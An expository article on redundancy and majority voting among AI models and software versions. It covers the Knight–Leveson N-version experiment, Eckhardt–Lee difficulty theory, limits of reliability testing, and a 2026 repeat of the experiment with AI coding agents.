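# Redundancy and voting among AI models: when it limits failures and when the models fail together

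## What redundancy among AI components is meant to do

In engineering, redundancy means using more components than a task needs so that the system can keep working when some of them fail. The computer aboard the Saturn V, the rocket of the Apollo moon missions, ran its logic in three channels at once and took a vote among them, according to the NASA Office of Logic Design. Engineers now apply the same idea to artificial intelligence. Some run identical copies of one model side by side, some let a panel of different models vote, and some have many machines train a single model together. Copies and panels both cost more than one model, and the extra cost is justified only where the components go wrong on different inputs. If every component makes the same mistake on the same input, comparing their outputs won't reveal it. The central question about redundancy in AI is how much protection remains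 in that situation.

### Three designs from one catalogue

In software engineering, a pattern is a reusable solution to a recurring problem. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) collects patterns for AI systems from 205 academic sources and 69 others, mostly company and government material. Three of the patterns spread work over several AI components: the multi-model decision maker, homogeneous redundancy and the federated learner. The catalogue records recommended practice, not measured results, and Lu and colleagues left testing the catalogue's effectiveness in industrial projects to later work. CSIRO, the Australian national science agency where the researchers work, also keeps a web page on each pattern.

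A multi-model decision maker uses several different models to make one decision and combines their outputs with a fixed rule. One example from the catalogue is a vehicle that runs different algorithms for visual perception. Lu and colleagues have two separate aims for the design. The first is to use different models in different contexts, such as one per geographic region. Only one model then handles any given input, so there are no outputs to compare, and the gain comes from matching the model to the context. The second is fault tolerance, which requires several models to handle the same input and the system to cross-check their results. *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) had already listed cross-validation and fault tolerance as the benefits of the design, which it called a "multi-model predictor".

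Using several models requires development effort that grows in proportion to their number, along with wider skills and longer training, according to CSIRO's *Multi-Model Decision-Maker*. The known uses listed on the same page are not entirely relevant here, because they all pool models to get better predictions. They include scikit-learn (a Python package that can pool several learning algorithms), an Amazon fraud-detection product that adds an anomaly detector to a conventional model, and an IBM language service that combines several emotion detectors. CSIRO gives no case in which one model caught another's failure.

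Homogeneous redundancy is redundancy among identical components, such as the two brake control components in the catalogue's example. The system accepts a result only if the copies agree, and a user or operator can review any disagreement. Lu and colleagues propose the design for cases where an AI component is so uncertain that it may make an unethical decision, or where hardware produces malicious data. CSIRO's *Homogeneous Redundancy* describes three examples, which mostly duplicate hardware. Tesla's driving computer has two AI chips and acts on their consensus. Waymo duplicates braking, steering and the inertial sensors that help to locate the vehicle, and Baidu's autonomous minibus has redundancy from the sensors through to the algorithm modules.

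The federated learner is on the list for another reason. In federated learning, many machines, called clients, keep their own data, use it to compute updates to a shared model, and send only the updates to a server, which combines them into one model using a formula called the aggregation rule. A fleet of cars could train a perception model this way without any car handing over its recordings. CSIRO's *Federated Learner* addresses data privacy, not fault tolerance. The page lists "increased reliability" as a benefit, but only in one sentence about distributed systems in general, and it gives no mechanism. Training produces a single model, so when that model makes a decision, there is no second output to check it against. Redundancy matters during training, when some clients may stop responding or send bad updates.

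### Random and systematic faults

Whether copies or panels help depends on what goes wrong. *Failures and Failure Classification*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, explains that IEC 61508, an international standard on the safety of electronic control systems, divides the causes of failure into random hardware faults and systematic faults, which include software faults. A chip that breaks is a random fault, and so is a message with a corrupted bit. A systematic fault is a mistake built into the design that has no effect until a particular input triggers it. *Random Failure*, a glossary entry from the drilling contractors' trade association IADC, reproduces a definition that uses software bugs as the standard example and says they cause a failure "when the input data activate them".

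A trained model has systematic faults in this sense because its learned parameters are part of its design. If the training photographs contained no stop signs under snow, for example, every copy of the model will have the same gap in its parameters.

Suppose three copies of such a model run in a vehicle and receive the same image *x*. If the model is deterministic, meaning that the same input always yields the same output, every healthy copy returns the same output *f*(*x*). If a memory error changes the second copy's output, the other two still return *f*(*x*) and outvote it. But if *f*(*x*) is itself wrong because of the snow, all three copies return the same wrong output, and no rule based only on the outputs can detect the error. Adding more copies doesn't help. If the model is wrong on 10% of inputs because of its design, the triplicated system is wrong on the same 10%.

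Engineers knew this well before anyone triplicated a neural network. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avizienis et al. accept channels of identical design as a defence against physical faults, on the assumption that hardware components fail independently. For design faults, the defence depends on whether engineers can reproduce the fault. Some bugs appear only under a rare combination of internal state and outside requests, and restoring an earlier state and running the computation again can be enough for these. For bugs that recur whenever the same input does, as in the snow-covered sign example, Avizienis et al. require separate designs and separate implementations.

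Homogeneous redundancy therefore does about half of the job that the catalogue gives it. Identical copies guard against one rogue piece of hardware but not, in general, against an uncertain model. CSIRO attributes the uncertainty to the fact that developers cannot know, when they collect the training data, what data the system will receive in use. That is a systematic fault, and all the copies inherit it. Agreement between the copies is informative only if they differ in some way, such as each having its own camera or drawing its output partly at random, as language models often do. CSIRO lists running cost and delay as drawbacks, but not shared mistakes.

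Lu and colleagues also liken homogeneous redundancy to N-version programming, in which separate teams write N programs from one specification, and the system runs them together and votes on their outputs. The comparison is misleading because N-version programming deliberately uses different programs rather than copies. It is a form of heterogeneous redundancy, in which components are built differently for the same task. Its real successor in the catalogue is the multi-model decision maker.

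### Rules for combining outputs

A part called the voter compares the components' outputs and chooses the system's output. Lu and colleagues mention three rules for choosing: take the majority, accept only identical results, or let a person decide. Machine-learning engineers also often use a weighted vote.

The effect of a majority vote is easy to calculate under one strong assumption. Take three components that answer a yes-or-no question, each wrong with probability *p*, and let their failures be independent, so that knowing one component failed does not change the chance that another did. The majority is wrong if exactly two components are wrong or if all three are. A particular pair fails while the remaining component is right with probability *p*²(1 − *p*), and there are three such pairs. All three fail with probability *p*³. Hence

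P(majority wrong) = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

With *p* = 10% the sum is 0.027 + 0.001, so the majority errs 2.8% of the time, and three mediocre components have made one fairly good one. With *p* = 60% it is 0.432 + 0.216, and the majority errs 64.8% of the time, more often than any member. The switch comes at one half. The vote lowers the error rate by *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*p*), which is positive below *p* = 50% and negative above it. (On questions with many possible answers, two wrong components may also disagree with each other. Part of the 2.8% then shows up as a three-way split, which the system can at least detect.)

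Requiring all three components to agree makes wrong outputs rarer but leaves some inputs without an answer. On the same assumptions, with *p* = 10%, all three are right 72.9% of the time and all three are wrong 0.1% of the time, so wrong outputs are 28 times rarer than under majority rule. The components disagree on the remaining 27% of inputs, and the system has to abstain, either by declining to answer or by passing the case to a person. That may be acceptable for a fraud filter. A car at speed must either brake or not, so its designers need a safe fallback before they can use the rule. With only two components, a disagreement also shows that one of them is wrong without showing which.

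If a person reviews the disagreements, they have to check 27% of cases. They never see the 0.1% in which all the components fail together, because those cases look exactly like successes. The 0.1% figure is also the most sensitive to the assumption that components fail independently. When components tend to fail together, they disagree less often, so the reviewer has fewer cases to check and more errors go unreviewed. Lu and colleagues also allow for a person who looks at all the models' outputs and makes the final decision. In principle, that person could catch the shared errors, but checking every case gives up most of the labour that automation was supposed to save.

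A weighted vote counts more accurate components more heavily. If both answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely beforehand, and components fail independently and are equally likely to err in either direction, the best weight for a component with error rate *e* is the logarithm of (1 − *e*)/*e*. A component that errs 5% of the time then gets a weight of about 2.94, and two that err 20% of the time get about 1.39 each. The two weaker components have a combined weight of only 2.77, so the strongest component always decides the result and the system errs 5% of the time. A simple majority vote among the same three errs 5.6% of the time, slightly more often than the best component alone. The weights are only as good as the estimates of the error rates, and the formula treats two models that share all their mistakes as two separate pieces of evidence.

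### When the voter fails

All of these figures assume a voter that never errs. If each component is wrong once in a thousand cases, a system of three with a perfect voter gives a wrong output about 3 times in a million. If the voter goes wrong once in ten thousand cases, that rises to about 103 in a million. The system is still roughly ten times better than a single component, but the voter causes nearly all of its failures.

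The classic remedy is to replicate the voter too. In a 1962 analysis of triple redundancy in computers, Lyons replaced the single voting circuit with three identical ones. The two arrangements are equally reliable if voting circuits never fail, but if they can fail, the triplicated version has the advantage that one broken voter need not stop the computer. Avizienis et al. state more generally that fault-tolerance mechanisms need protection against their own faults, and they name replication of the voter as an example. For AI components, this is only a partial solution. Comparing two bits is trivial, but two perception models may draw slightly different boxes around the same pedestrian, and somebody has to decide how much overlap counts as agreement. Replicating the voter doesn't protect against a bad threshold, because it is a systematic fault that all three identical voters share.

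A voter that works perfectly can also hide damage. Suppose one of three channels fails permanently and always gives the wrong answer. The majority is then right only if both of the other channels are right. If each of them has a 10% error rate, that happens 81% of the time, so the system errs on 19% of inputs, compared with 10% for a single channel without redundancy. The voter still delivers an answer every time, so the failure isn't visible from outside. The engineers of the Saturn V computer therefore added a disagreement detector, a circuit that alerted the ground equipment whenever a voter's inputs were not identical. The NASA Office of Logic Design stresses the detector's value in checks before launch, because a hidden failure would have sent the rocket up with a less reliable computer than one without redundancy. An AI system that votes without logging disagreements can hide failures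 in the same way.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The three-component formula is a special case of a result that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785, with juries and assemblies in mind. Let an odd number *n* of voters decide between two options, one of them correct, and let each be wrong with probability *p*. The majority is wrong when more than half of them are, so with independent failures

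P(majority wrong) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick the *k* voters who err. Condorcet's theorem is that if each voter is right with probability above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises with every pair of voters added and approaches certainty. If each is right with probability below one half, it falls toward zero. The reason is the law of large numbers: in a large group the share of correct votes settles close to each voter's own chance of being correct, and all that matters then is on which side of one half it settles.

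| Error rate of each component | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 29.0% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 71.0% |

Adding more barely competent components to a vote improves the result, but slowly. In the middle row, seven components with a 40% error rate are still far worse together than one component with a 10% error rate.

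The theorem requires that each model be right more than half the time and that the models err independently. Whether a model meets the first condition depends on the input as well as on the model. A classifier that errs on 10% of ordinary photographs may err on 60% of those taken at night. On the night photographs, a vote among several such classifiers is less accurate than a single classifier, even if the vote's overall accuracy is high.

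Independence is the more demanding condition. Coincident failures, in which two or more components fail on the same input, happen even under independence; at a 10% error rate, any two components fail together on 1% of inputs. Correlated failures are coincident failures that occur more often than independence would produce, and they make voting less effective. Suppose that 2% of inputs defeat every component, and that on all other inputs the components fail independently, at a rate that keeps each one's total at 10%. A majority vote of three is then wrong on 3.9% of inputs, compared with 2.8% under full independence. That loss is modest, but as the panel grows, its error rate falls only toward 2%, whereas under full independence it would fall toward zero. Avizienis et al. call this shortfall "lack of failure independence coverage" and count it among the basic limits of fault tolerance.

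Errors can in principle be negatively correlated, which would be better than independence. If three components' errors never overlapped, their majority would never be wrong. But designers have no simple way to build components that fail on different inputs. Building them separately does not guarantee even independence, as John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in 1986 with programs that different people had written from the same specification.

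## The 1986 Knight–Leveson experiment and the theory of shared difficulty

N-version programming is meant to protect against design faults by having teams write their programs without consulting each other. How well this works depends on how often the programs fail on the same inputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that analyses of the method had assumed independent failures. On that basis, some advocates concluded that each program could be less reliable than a program used alone would have to be, and that savings on checking would pay for the extra versions. One suggestion was to buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists.

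Engineers were already using separately written programs in safety-critical equipment. On the Airbus A310, two programs on different microprocessors controlled the slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that give a wing extra lift at low speed. The system compared the two outputs continuously and disconnected itself if they differed by more than a threshold for longer than a preset delay. It could disconnect without identifying the faulty program because backup procedures allowed the aircraft to fly on and land safely. The danger was that both programs would produce the same wrong output, which the comparison could not detect.

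Nobody had measured how likely that was. Researchers in two earlier experiments had counted an output as correct whenever two programs agreed on it, so they could not have noticed a shared mistake.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Students in graduate and senior classes wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine in Knight's department at the University of Virginia and eighteen in Leveson's at the University of California, Irvine. The task came from an aerospace company and concerned a simple anti-missile system. Each program received up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane, checked fifteen geometric conditions (for example, whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius) and decided whether to launch an interceptor. For each input, it had to report 241 yes-or-no results, including intermediate ones, and a single wrong result counted as a failure.

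Knight and Leveson took care to keep the programs separate and the comparison fair. The students could consult textbooks but not each other. Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification before using it, because an earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in it. They also gave every student the same function for comparing real numbers, so that harmless rounding differences would not look like failures. Each program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. The cases differed from program to program, because a common test might have removed the same faults from all of them.

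All the programs that passed then ran on a million random inputs, and Knight and Leveson checked the results against a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar, so if such an event occurred every ten minutes, the million inputs would correspond to about twenty years of operation.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst of the 27 still succeeded on 99% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255. The standard deviation of the expected count is only about 11, so the observed count was roughly 100 standard deviations too high, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence. Many of the joint failures involved more than two programs: three failed together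 on 343 inputs, four on 242, and five or more on 119, including two inputs on which eight failed.

Programs from different universities failed on the same inputs, so the students' shared classrooms do not explain the overlap. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one program from Irvine failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on 936 inputs in total, so if the two had failed independently, the expected overlap would have been about 0.3 inputs.

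Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. In one shared fault, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. With unlimited precision this gives the same answer, but the cosine curve is almost flat near 0° and 180°, so a computer can treat the cosines of two different angles as equal. This fault made each of the four programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times.

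The other geometric fault concerned three points on a straight line. A program can check for this by taking one point as the corner of an angle and measuring the angle between the other two. The points are in line if the angle is 180°, with the corner between the others, or 0°, with the corner at one end. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. The omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, because the rest of their code differed. The first program also failed on all 37 inputs that made the second fail.

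Knight and Leveson ruled out the specification as the source of these mistakes and offered two other explanations. The first is that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. In a questionnaire, the students named surprisingly similar parts of the task as the most difficult. The second is that programmers may also make many individual mistakes, but compilers and tests may catch more of those and leave the shared misconceptions behind.

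### The Eckhardt–Lee model

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee of NASA had already worked out the mathematics of uneven difficulty in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). The paper starts from all the programs that programmers might write for a given specification. For any input *x*, θ(*x*) is the share of those programs that fail on *x*. This is also the chance that a randomly chosen one fails on *x*, so θ measures how difficult the input is.

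Now choose two programs separately. On a fixed input *x* their failures are independent, because the choice of one program has no effect on the choice of the other, and both fail with probability θ(*x*)². But a system in use receives many different inputs. The chance that both programs fail on a random input is the average of θ(*x*)² over all of them, and by the definition of variance

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

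The first term on the right is the value we would get if programs failed independently, since E[θ] is the average failure rate of a single program. The second is the variance of the difficulty across inputs. A variance cannot be negative, and this one is zero only if all inputs that occur in use are equally difficult. Programs developed entirely separately therefore still have correlated failures whenever some of those inputs are harder than others.

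Suppose that 90% of inputs are easy, with θ = 0.01, and 10% are hard, with θ = 0.5. The majority formula for three components applies within each group, where failures are independent, and the overall rates are averages weighted by group size.

| Inputs | One program fails | Two programs both fail | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (90%) | 1% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Hard (10%) | 50% | 25% | 50% |
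| All | 5.9% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| All, if failures were independent | 5.9% | 0.35% | 1.0% |

Voting lowers the failure rate from 5.9% to 5.0%, but would have lowered it to 1.0% if the programs failed independently. Almost all of the remaining failures come from the hard inputs, where voting has no effect because each program is right only half the time. Hard inputs make up 10% of the total but account for 5.0 of the 5.9 percentage points of failure, so if one program has failed, there is an 85% chance that the input is hard. The chance that a second program fails on the same input is then about 43%, compared with 5.9% when nothing is known about the input.

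Adding programs doesn't help much. With θ at exactly 0.5 on the hard inputs, no number of programs brings the failure rate below 5%. If θ on those inputs were 0.6, seven voting programs would fail more often (7.1%) than a single program (6.9%). Three would do best, at 6.5%, and five would fail 6.8% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting cannot increase the average failure rate if no input makes more than half of the possible programs fail. If some inputs do, the effect of voting depends on how often the system receives them.

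In the model, redundancy can also lose much of its benefit when no input is especially hard. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, no program fails on 99% of inputs, only 10% of programs fail on the hardest inputs, and the average program fails twice in ten thousand runs. If the programs failed independently, five would bring the system's failure probability below one in a billion, but with the variation in difficulty it takes seventeen. Eckhardt and Lee chose these difficulty levels for illustration because they had almost no data on real ones.

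The model has limited use because estimating θ for even one input would require many separately written programs, which no ordinary project has. Its results are also averages over all the pairs of programs that a project might have produced, so two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs even if most pairs do not.

An input can also be "hard" for reasons that have little to do with what confuses programmers. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes error masking, which he and his colleagues found in programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor. Suppose an output is "yes" if any one of several conditions is true. If a program evaluates one condition wrongly, the mistake doesn't affect the output if another condition is true. It shows only when all the others are false, which happens on the same inputs in every version of the program.

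Suppose the other conditions are all false on a share *P*₀ of inputs, and two programs contain unrelated internal errors that occur at rates *a* and *b*. The errors are visible only on those inputs, so the programs visibly fail at rates *aP*₀ and *bP*₀. If these failures were independent, the joint rate would be *abP*₀². The true joint rate is *abP*₀, which is 1/*P*₀ times as high. If *P*₀ is 1%, the two programs fail together 100 times as often as independence predicts, even though their programmers made completely different mistakes.

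The anti-missile task contains many such "any one of these" conditions, and Bishop suggests that it may be close to a worst case. Part of the tenfold excess that Knight and Leveson found may therefore be peculiar to their problem. But masking can't fully explain correlated failures. Bishop also reviewed a NASA experiment with 20 programs for an aircraft's motion sensors. There was little scope for masking, but shared faults still limited the average three-program system to a fourfold reduction in failure rate compared with a single program.

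### Choosing different methods on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee treat all the programs as products of one development process. In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to two processes, which might use different programming languages or different ways of testing. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain the extension. Each method now has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and if one program comes from each,

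P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard under method A also tend to be hard under method B. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative. In the earlier example, if the 10% of inputs that are hard under method A are easy under method B, and a different 10% are hard under B, each program still fails 5.9% of the time. But both fail on only 0.11% of inputs, compared with 2.5% for two programs from the same method and 0.35% under independence. Deliberate diversity can therefore, in principle, make joint failures rarer than they would be under independence.

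Bishop reports a real instance from the reactor programs. Two programs contained faults in similar functions, but one fault could only produce a wrong "1" and the other only a wrong "0", so whenever one program was wrong, the other was right. But when Littlewood and Miller applied their model to the Knight–Leveson data, they found a positive correlation. They found a negative correlation in an experiment in which researchers had planted errors, a case that Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived.

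The main difficulty for a project manager is not knowing in advance which methods have complementary weaknesses. Quality also matters. If method B is very different from method A but much worse, two programs from A may still fail together less often than one from each. Littlewood and colleagues nevertheless expect some benefit from mixing methods of equal quality, because even a positive covariance will usually be smaller than the variance that results from using one method twice. They warn that when a system takes a majority vote of three programs, some combinations of methods do worse than three programs from a single method, so the advantage of diversity in a pair does not always carry over to a vote.

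### The dispute over the experiment

The experiment drew years of criticism, mostly from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had helped introduce N-version programming in the 1970s, and from three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. According to the method's "fundamental conjecture", as Avizienis had called it, separate programming efforts would make similar errors in two or more versions unlikely. In 1990 Knight and Leveson quoted the objections and answered them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

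Critics objected that students had written the programs casually, without common development rules, and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedure would not do for life-critical software but denied that the programs were poor. The programs' average failure rate was 0.07%, compared with 27% in an earlier experiment by Kelly and Avizienis, though Knight and Leveson acknowledged that the inputs in that experiment may have been chosen for difficulty. The UCLA experiments had also used students. Knight and Leveson explained that the acceptance test only checked that a program was fit to enter the experiment, after its author had already tested it.

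More testing might not have removed the shared faults. Leveson and Timothy Shimeall had studied eight versions of another program and found that extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults behind correlated failures. Knight and Leveson also could not say whether professionals would share fewer mistakes than students. They had only individual cases, such as an Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience whose program failed on the same inputs as the program of a Virginia student with no professional experience.

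The critics also had a competing result from a UCLA study, in which teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages. Only one identical pair turned up among the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults were the wrong thing to count. A voter compares outputs, and two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, as had often happened in their own experiment. The published UCLA papers contained no statistical test of independence. NASA's experiment with 20 programs, in which Kelly himself took part, did include one, and the researchers reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

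Avizienis and Lyu also objected that the anti-missile problem was too small to allow much diversity. Its specification was six pages long, compared with 64 for the flight-control program. Knight and Leveson considered both programs small by industrial standards and argued that the longer specification had reduced diversity, because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate values. A voter that compares intermediate values limits how differently the programs can work, because every program must compute those values, and this problem applies to both sides' experiments.

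Joseph's objection to the definition of failure is harder to dismiss. He argued that an N-version system gives a wrong result only if several programs make similar errors at the same time, whereas Knight and Leveson counted any failure by a majority. They answered that a system which produces no output when it should has also failed. That is right for a system that must keep working, but for equipment like the A310's flap control, which can safely disconnect, a detected disagreement is much less serious than an undetected error. The count of 1,255 does not separate the two. (In response to a related complaint, Knight and Leveson had the votes retaken on each of the 241 results separately, and the outcome did not change.)

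Later work partly supports the critics' view that disciplined development matters. Lyu ran another flight-control experiment with stricter communication rules and much more testing. Bishop reports that after its first acceptance test, the average three-program system failed about 13 times less often than a single program, and that after the second test, 11 of the 12 programs had no known faults. Good development practice evidently reduces the number of faults programs can share. But it did not make the remaining failures independent, and Bishop still concludes that nobody can assume design faults are independent.

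### Whether voting pays without independence

Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for their programs. They advised against using N-version programming in crucial systems if the reliability analysis assumed independence. According to Littlewood and colleagues, many readers, particularly in the United States, took the result as a reason not to use diverse software at all.

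The same data can support the opposite view. In their 1990 reply, Knight and Leveson give an average failure rate of 0.00004 for systems of three programs, compared with 0.0007 for single programs. Voting therefore reduced failures by a factor of about 17. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been more than 600, based on their individual failure rates. Correlated failures eliminated most of the theoretical gain, but the remaining gain was still substantial.

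Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that voting among several programs can be worthwhile even if they don't fail independently. The practical alternative is to spend more effort on a single program, so voting is the better choice if it improves reliability more than that effort would. After analysing the Knight–Leveson data, Hatton concluded that several diverse programs are more reliable than one "good" program and cost-effective in the long run, especially where failure is expensive.

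The 17-fold gain is relative to the average student program, so it is hard to compare voting fairly with a single good program. Pike (2009), in *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time*, accepts that voting improves reliability but thinks the improvement is too small to justify the cost when other kinds of fault tolerance are available. He cites a 2001 article by Lui Sha, who asked whether a team with limited time and money should write one program or three and almost always preferred one. Littlewood and colleagues argue for the other side that as testing removes the frequent faults from a program, the remaining faults become harder to find and each matters less, so improving one program further may cost more than writing a second. They found too little published data to settle the question.

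Aircraft manufacturers have also disagreed about diverse software. Airbus used it in the flight controls of the A320 family. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which Boeing considered an important protection against errors in the requirements.

A better argument for voting may be that developers don't know how good their program is. Six of the 27 programs in the experiment never failed, and a system using any one of them alone would have gained nothing from a vote. But the acceptance test could not have identified those six. A program that fails once in a thousand inputs has an 82% chance of passing 200 random tests. Littlewood and colleagues therefore describe diversity as insurance against getting an unusually unreliable program. The insurance is imperfect, since some three-program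 systems in the experiment were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

Bishop's calculations suggest that diversity works best when the programs are already good. If each program has a 50% chance of being fault-free, the chance that at least two of three are fault-free is also 50%, so voting gains nothing in the worst case, where all faulty programs share the same fault. If each program has a 99% chance, a faulty majority is over 30 times less likely than a faulty single program. He therefore recommends using diversity in addition to careful quality control.

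### The limits of testing

Even a developer who accepts Hatton's argument may need to know how reliable a particular system is. The most critical functions of civil aircraft must usually have a failure probability of no more than one in a billion per hour of flight. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, showed that testing cannot establish reliability close to this level.

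A system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission has an average time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Testing a single copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Repairing faults along the way does not shorten the process enough, because the last few faults appear so rarely.

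Independence would get around this. Suppose tests show that each of three programs fails about once in a million executions, which is feasible to measure. If the failures are independent, a majority fails about three times in a trillion executions. If the programs run once a second, that is roughly one majority failure in 100 million hours, which is too rare to measure directly. Without independence, the same test results are compatible with anything from no majority failures to about one in a hundred hours.

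A developer also cannot check for independence at this level. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and the programs fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting a hundred years would most likely contain no coincident failure. The testers might then assume independence and calculate a system failure rate of 3 in 10 billion hours, more than 300 times too low. A model that allows for correlation does not solve the problem, because estimating its parameters would also require impossibly long tests.

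The argument shows only that no experiment can demonstrate that voting has produced an extremely reliable system, though it may still do so. Experiments can support more modest claims. If a system handles *n* random demands without failing, its developers can be 99% confident that its failure probability is below about 4.6/*n*. Littlewood and colleagues note that a target of one failure in 10,000 demands requires about 46,000 demands without a failure. Engineers completed a test of that size on the system that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. Such a test can treat a voting system as a single unit, with no assumption about how its components fail.

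Butler and Finelli describe a similar limit on experiments like Knight and Leveson's. Researchers can count coincident failures only in systems that fail fairly often, so such experiments can refute independence but cannot confirm it for the most reliable software. Programs that fail often enough to study are still common, and in 2026 researchers repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students.

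## The same experiment repeated with AI coding agents in 2026

Each extra version of a program used to mean paying another programmer, but coding agents have made extra versions cheap. A coding agent is a language model running inside a program, called a harness, that lets it read files, run code and correct its own mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave such agents the specification that Knight and Leveson had given to students. The study used five harnesses (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 models between them, and asked each model for one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust, making 69 combinations of model and language.

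Each agent received the original specification word for word, fifteen worked examples and the function for comparing real numbers, with no hint about which algorithms to use. Forty-eight of the 69 programs passed an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Twelve of the other 21 failed because the agent did not deliver the required file, five because the program crashed immediately and four because it gave a wrong answer. All six Cursor programs passed, but only eight of the fifteen Gemini programs did. Pascal had the lowest pass rate of the three languages, with 13 out of 23.

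The 48 programs then ran on a million random inputs. As in 1986, one wrong result among the 241 counted as a failure. Ron and colleagues judged the outputs against their own reference program, which they had checked with 82 unit tests, a far lighter check than the 1986 reference received. Twenty-seven of the 48 programs agreed with the new reference on every input, which makes serious errors in it unlikely but does not exclude a mistake that all of them share. In 1986 only six programs out of 27 had a perfect record. (Ron and colleagues write that 24 of the 1986 programs failed, but the original count is 21.)

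### Failures on exactly the same inputs

Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 115, so Ron and colleagues rejected independence. The observed number is 3.7 times the expected number, compared with ten times in 1986, but one unreliable program makes the 2026 ratio misleadingly low. It failed on 10,469 inputs, more than ten times as many as any other, so its failures would often coincide with others by chance, and it accounts for roughly 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. Without it, the expected number would be about 31 and the observed number would still be 429, about fourteen times as many.

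Changing the language or the harness did little to stop two programs from failing on exactly the same inputs. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of those from the same harness did so (34 of 52), compared with 55% of those from different harnesses (87 of 158) and 55% of those in different languages (81 of 146). However, pairs from different harnesses more often had no failures in common (32%, compared with 12% of pairs from the same harness).

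The published counts imply that 18 programs (eight in Rust, five in Pascal and five in Python) failed on the same 419 inputs. In 1986, by contrast, no input caused more than eight programs to fail, and the programs of four students who had made the same mistake with cosines rarely failed on the same inputs.

The agents' main mistake was also one of geometry. Two of the fifteen conditions test whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that encloses all three points. Many of the agents' programs instead computed the circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three. The two circles are the same if the triangle has no angle above 90°. If one angle is above 90°, the smallest enclosing circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the circumcircle can be far larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5,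 1) fit in a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, a program with this fault wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

One of the two conditions is true if any eligible set of three points fails to fit, so a program can misjudge one set and still evaluate the condition correctly because another set really doesn't fit. Bishop described this masking, and it may explain why such a basic error affected only 419 inputs in a million.

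In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990), Brilliant, Knight and Leveson found that the students' programs failed on the same inputs partly because of equivalent errors and partly because different errors showed up on the same inputs. They expected minor changes in the development environment to have little effect on such faults. The agents' programs failed together almost entirely because of equivalent errors, and changing the harness or programming language did not prevent them.

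### What the vote removed

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and counted a group as failing on an input if at least two of its members failed. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a group failed 131 times. Sixty-eight percent of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy.

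That average depends on the program with 10,469 failures, which accounts for 56% of all the failures by single programs. Without it, the average single program would fail 173 times and the average group 123 times, so voting would remove 29% of the failures instead of 66%. Because the program fails on about 1% of inputs, it had only a 12% chance of passing the acceptance test of 200 random cases and entering the experiment.

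The totals that Ron and colleagues published are enough to work out which failures the vote removed:

| Inputs | Programs failing on each | Average failures, single program | Average failures, group of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 419 inputs with the circle fault | 18 | 157 | 131 |
| 10 other shared inputs | 2 | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| 11,035 inputs that defeat one program | 1 | 230 | 0 |
| All | | 387 | 131 |

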